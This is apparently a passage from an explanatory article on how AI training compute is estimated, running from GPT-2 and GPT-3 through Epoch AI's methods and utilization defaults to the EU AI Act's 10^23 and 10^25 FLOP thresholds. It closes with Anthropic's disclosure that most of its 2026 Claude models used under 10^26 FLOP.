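Newer chips and lower rental prices therefore account for a factor of about five. Software, including a faster fused kernel for attention, explains much of the gain in utilization. Using a single server also helped, because the GPUs never had to wait for a slower network.

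By far the largest saving came from doing less arithmetic. The new model's layers have about 680 million parameters, less than half of GPT-2's total. Its operation count implies that it trained on at most about 10 billion tokens, while GPT-2 would have processed more than 200 billion in a week at 20 percent utilization. Better training methods and better text both let a model learn more from each token. The methods included changes to the network's design and a newer optimizer called Muon. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value.

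Separating the effects of methods and text would require training with the new code on GPT-2's original data, or with the old code on the new data. Switching nanochat to another data set in March 2026 gives some idea of how much the text matters, since it cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The CORE score also fell slightly but stayed above GPT-2's, so part of the reduction came from beating GPT-2 by a smaller margin.

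The $73 model beat GPT-2 on CORE by less than 1 percent. CORE combines 22 results, so it can rise while some of them get worse, and it does not measure how well a model writes or how accurately it predicts ordinary web text. Educational text may also resemble the test questions more closely than the web pages OpenAI collected for GPT-2 do. Karpathy chose the recipe after many experiments aimed at raising this score, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 years before CORE existed. Neither the $73 nor the $43,000 for GPT-2 includes the cost of experiments.

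## From 2018 to 2026: how these figures enter estimates of training compute

Studies of growth in AI training compute represent each training run by its date and total number of operations. The language models of 2018 to 2020 appeared while researchers disagreed about the growth rate, and they changed estimates of it. Since 2025, such compute estimates have also helped determine which models European Union rules cover.

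### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018 and often cited as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The series starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two GPUs, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute. BERT came out a few months too late to be included.

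OpenAI counted operations when a paper gave enough detail and otherwise estimated compute from hardware time, usually assuming 33 percent utilization. It aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three and checked most of its figures with the researchers who had trained the models. For some systems it published both calculations, in petaflop/s-days.

| System | Operation count | Hardware time | Assumed utilization | Utilization implied by the count |
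|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 33% | 31% |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 50% | about 60% |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 33% | 24% |

The methods differ by at most 40 percent in these examples, which hardly matters for a series that grows 300,000-fold.

### GPT-3 and the missing doublings

Multiplying AlexNet's training compute by 300,000 gives about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached about 970,000 petaflop/s-days by May 2020. GPT-3, published that month, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 1/270 of that.

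Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI described it. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the following three years. By Lyzhov's estimate, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's figures imply a ratio closer to 2.1, slightly more than one doubling but still far below the trend. Lyzhov thought a run would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to the trend. This estimate was cautious, because extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero already gives a wider gap in 2020.

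AlphaGo Zero had already reached thousands of petaflop/s-days in 2017, and GPT-3 was in the same range in 2020, which is evidence of a slowdown. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, held instead that the trend was steady because GPT-3 had reached the predicted range.

The training compute of language models grew very fast in these years. BERT-Large took about 3.1 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3, 19 months later, took nearly 1,200 times as much, a doubling time of less than two months. Much of this growth was catching up with AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing program that had already used about 550 times as much compute as BERT-Large. No language model before GPT-3 came close to that amount.

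### Separate trends for ordinary and very large models

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. It finds that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months after that. It treats very large models from late 2015 onward, starting with an early version of AlphaGo, as a separate group and finds that their compute doubled every 9.9 months. That group has only 16 models, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from 7.7 to 17.1 months.

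Their data are consistent with OpenAI's. For roughly the same years, 2012 to 2017, they give a doubling time of 3.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI got such a fast trend because it fitted one line to both groups. AlphaGo and its successors appeared near the end of the period and used far more compute than everything else, which made the line steeper.

The table compares the language models with the trends that Sevilla and colleagues fitted for 2016 to 2022. The ratios are approximate because they come from rounded values for the ends of each trend line.

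| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the ordinary trend | Compared with the very large trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2.7 × 10^20 | 1.7 times | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 | 1.9–3.8 × 10^21 | 7–15 times | 4–7% |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 4.5 × 10^21 | 9 times | 6% |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion | 7.8 × 10^21 | 13 times | 10% |
| Turing-NLG | 1.6 × 10^22 | 15 times | 14% |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 200 times | 220% |

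BERT-Large was close to the trend for ordinary models, and GPT-3 was above even the trend for very large models. The four models in between fit neither trend well, which is a reason to doubt that there were two distinct groups. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident of the distinction. They first picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a numerical cutoff that reproduced their choice.

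AlphaGo Zero similarly affects which models hold the record. If it and AlphaGo Master, another version of AlphaGo, stay in the data, no language model before GPT-3 sets a record. Without them, Nvidia's 3.9-billion-parameter BERT becomes one of the record holders of 2019.

More recently, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that pre-training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. That is half as fast as OpenAI's trend and nearly twice as fast as the 2022 trend for very large models. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown among those models might be noise.

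### How Epoch AI rates its estimates

Epoch AI's database gives each model a confidence label that corresponds to a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A single label covers compute, parameters and data set size, and reflects whichever is least certain.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations because estimates based on hardware usually depend on an assumed utilization. Hardware details are also often missing, and Epoch AI's database has the number of chips for only 860 of its 3,731 models. Epoch AI labels an estimate Confident when the developer reports everything needed to calculate it. An estimate that assumes a utilization is usually Confident too, because the typical range is narrow. Epoch AI labels an estimate Speculative when the training time and hardware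 are guesses or come from secondhand reports, as they do for GPT-4.

The last column below applies those rules to what developers disclosed about the six models.

| Model | What an outsider has to assume | Confidence the rules suggest |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Number of short passages per batch | Confident or Likely |
| GPT-2 | Utilization, plus secondhand hardware and time | Likely or Speculative |
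| RoBERTa | Exact batch size, since the paper rounds it | Confident |
| Megatron-LM | Nothing | Confident |
| Turing-NLG | Nothing | Confident |
| GPT-3 | Nothing, since OpenAI published the total | Confident |

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 matches a week of training on 32 TPU devices at 20 percent utilization. Other interpretations of OpenAI's hardware range from 32 chips to 256 devices. These would change the total by at most a factor of eight, so Epoch AI's confidence rating of "Likely" seems fair.

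Epoch AI's estimate of RoBERTa's training compute, 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, is almost twice the operation count for 500,000 steps. The discrepancy is small enough for a Confident label, but it shows that the entry for even a well-documented run can be off by a factor of two.

### Where a default of 30 percent comes from

When a developer discloses only the chips and the training time, estimating the compute requires assuming a utilization. OpenAI based its assumption of 33 percent on its own experience with GPUs from before most V100 language-model runs. Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs, and tells its staff to look at comparable models from the same period. V100 runs with known workloads are therefore useful for testing the default utilization and finding better values.

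| V100 run | Model utilization | Error from assuming 30% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, DeepSpeed, one server | 53% | 43% too low |
| BERT-Large, DeepSpeed, 1,024 GPUs | 37% | 19% too low |
| BERT-Large, Nvidia, 1,472 GPUs | 28% | 7% too high |
| GPT-3 | 20% (15% if the speed includes recomputation) | 50–100% too high |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion | 15% | 100% too high |

The 30 percent default is within a factor of two for all of these, except possibly RoBERTa. Its reported training time of one day implies 8 percent, but that time may be wrong. The default is about right for BERT-sized models, which fit on one GPU, and too high for the two models that developers had to split across several GPUs.

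This suggests a lower default utilization for some undisclosed runs of the period. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent for OpenAI's image model iGPT-L and estimates 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same type of chip in the same year, and at GPT-3's utilization the total for iGPT-L would be 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP. But iGPT-L was much smaller and may have run more efficiently, so neither estimate is clearly better. Karpathy reached 50 percent on a single server of H100s, so the upper half of Epoch AI's range is realistic on newer hardware.

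### BERT-Large and the number of tokens

Published estimates of BERT-Large's training compute differ by a factor of two, even though Google described the training in detail. Nearly all of the difference comes from D, the number of tokens.

| Basis of the estimate | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 256 passages in every batch, including the short ones | 43 billion | 0.9 × 10^20 |
| 131,072 tokens in every batch, as in Devlin's slides | 131 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 |
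| Brown and colleagues, in the GPT-3 paper | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10^20 |
| 64 TPU v2 chips for four days at 30% utilization | Not needed | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 64 TPU v3 chips for four days at 30% utilization | Not needed | 8.2 × 10^20 |

Brown and colleagues also used a slightly higher parameter count, which adds only 4 percent. They do not explain the figure of 250 billion tokens, but they may have assumed 512 passages per batch, as in the baseline for the LAMB tests, instead of the 256 in Google's paper. A million steps of that size, with 512 tokens per passage, would come to 262 billion tokens.

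Google's figure of about 40 passes over its text fits a total of 131 billion tokens. A total of 250 billion would mean about 76 passes, and 43 billion only 13. Hardware utilization doesn't rule out 250 billion tokens, which would imply 54 percent utilization even on the slower v2 chips, a high but possible rate. The number of passes is better evidence, so the best estimate is 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

### How far the error moves a trend

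Doubling the compute estimate for BERT-Large barely changes a long trend. The systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data span about 19 orders of magnitude, and a factor of two is less than a third of an order of magnitude. If their 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 were spread evenly over those years, doubling the estimate would change the fitted doubling time of 5.6 months by a few hours. For BERT-Large itself, the change is equivalent to getting the release date wrong by about half a year.

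Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of this size in their intervals by multiplying every estimate by a random number between one-half and two. They chose that range because the two counting methods had differed by about that much for a few papers. The intervals do not allow for larger mistakes, such as the fourfold error of counting GPT-2's 32 devices as 32 chips.

Comparisons over short periods depend more on which estimate is used. Using the lower total for BERT-Large, GPT-3 took 1,160 times as much compute, a doubling every 1.9 months between the two models. Using the GPT-3 paper's total for BERT-Large, it took 590 times as much, a doubling every 2.1 months.

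Errors shared by many estimates can also matter more than one bad entry. If every total were double the true value, the growth rate would stay the same. But if actual utilization had fallen gradually from 33 to 20 percent over ten years while researchers kept assuming 33, estimates based on hardware would exaggerate growth. The effect would still be small because the trend is so steep, with a true doubling time of 5.8 months appearing as 5.6.

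### The European Union's 10^23 line

A factor of two matters more when a law sets a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them and have a copyright policy, among other duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general-purpose. The main indicator is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

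GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, is just above that line, and none of the other language models in the table of trends reaches it. The line is only an indicator, so a speech-transcription model above it can fall outside the definition because it does only one thing, while a very versatile model below it can still qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the law.

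The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. It raised the threshold because several of its example models below 10^23 came from academic groups or nonprofits and were for research only. At 10^22, Turing-NLG would have qualified. Whether Megatron-LM qualified would have depended on the counting method, because Nvidia's total of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP includes recomputed activations and the operation count of 7.8 × 10^21 does not. Under the final guidelines, companies need not count recomputation.

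The Commission's guidelines describe the same two methods that researchers use, and cite Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper for the 6ND formula. A company may use any method it judges accurate to within 30 percent, and must count all operations equally whatever their precision. Companies know their own utilization, so they don't need a default, but the Commission assumes 50 percent in its hardware-based examples. In one example, that assumption determines whether the model exceeds the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. An image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100s comes to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, but at 30 percent utilization it would be 6.5 × 10^22.

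Outsiders therefore can't always tell which models the rules cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* includes a Commission spokesperson's explanation of the line and a count from Epoch AI, which had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

The examples also show how differently developers now divide compute between model size and training data. One model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 had nearly 300 times as many parameters but took only 2.4 times as much compute. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, and chose it partly because companies can estimate it easily.

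A second threshold in the AI Act, 10^25 FLOP, is about 30 times GPT-3's total. The law presumes that models above it pose systemic risk, so their developers have extra duties, such as evaluating safety and reporting serious incidents. For these models, total training compute also includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the company later discards. An outsider who knew only the number of parameters and training tokens would miss that compute.

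### Claude models under 10^26

The companies with the strongest models now usually keep their training compute secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a rare exception. It states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that public estimates had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the lead author of the 2020 paper the Commission cites. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who also worked on that paper, said the models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

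An earlier correction of this kind came in 2025, just after the researcher Ethan Mollick published a piece on new models. Anthropic told him that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, as quoted by Willison (2025).

Anthropic has a direct interest in how people measure its models, but the disclosure doesn't obviously serve that interest. McCandlish used it to argue that a legal threshold of 10^26 would miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The disclosure is still hard to check because it covers "most" models without naming them and gives no figures for parameters, tokens or chips.

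Several plausible assumptions can add up to a large error, as one outside estimate shows. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. These models are thought to use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones.

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
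| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The number format matters, as it did on the V100, because it changes the GPU's peak speed. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so half as many GPUs working in 16-bit do a quarter of the operations that the full number would do in 8-bit in the same time. Nesov chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, so they can't confirm it. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for the company's largest models to exceed 10^26.

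The statement also shows the danger of extending old trends. If training compute had grown by a factor of four to five each year since GPT-3, the largest runs of late 2026 would take about 3 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, at least 25 times the compute used for most of that year's Claude models. The trend may still hold for larger models at Anthropic or elsewhere, but a model's release date and reputation are poor guides to its compute.

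### What outsiders can still check

Without figures for parameters, tokens or chips, neither counting method works, and outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Spending puts an upper limit on the compute a run could have used. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At $3 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $210 million, or 2 percent of that. The company could clearly afford much larger runs, but the total also covers experiments and serving customers, so outsiders can't tell from it how large any run was.

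The price of using a model gives a rough idea of its size, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token and so costs more to run. Nesov's estimates rely partly on this reasoning, which requires guessing the company's profit margin and its utilization while serving customers. Nesov lowered the utilization guess from between 60 and 70 percent to about 40 percent.

Epoch AI also estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. This assumes that developers get similar results from the same compute. If a model was trained more efficiently than those used to fit the curve, the method overestimates its compute, which is the direction of error Kaplan described. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting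 the curves to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

Total operation counts have also become less informative, because two models with the same total can differ widely in ability. After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that for one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, this stage took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training but improved the model far more per operation.

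Kaplan's article and an earlier one from OpenAI also show how well each company's models predict text after pre-training, going back several years. These curves show outsiders whether the models are improving, but not how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Regulators may be able to find out more, because the Commission expects companies to document how they estimated their compute, what they assumed and how uncertain the result is. It does not require them to publish this.
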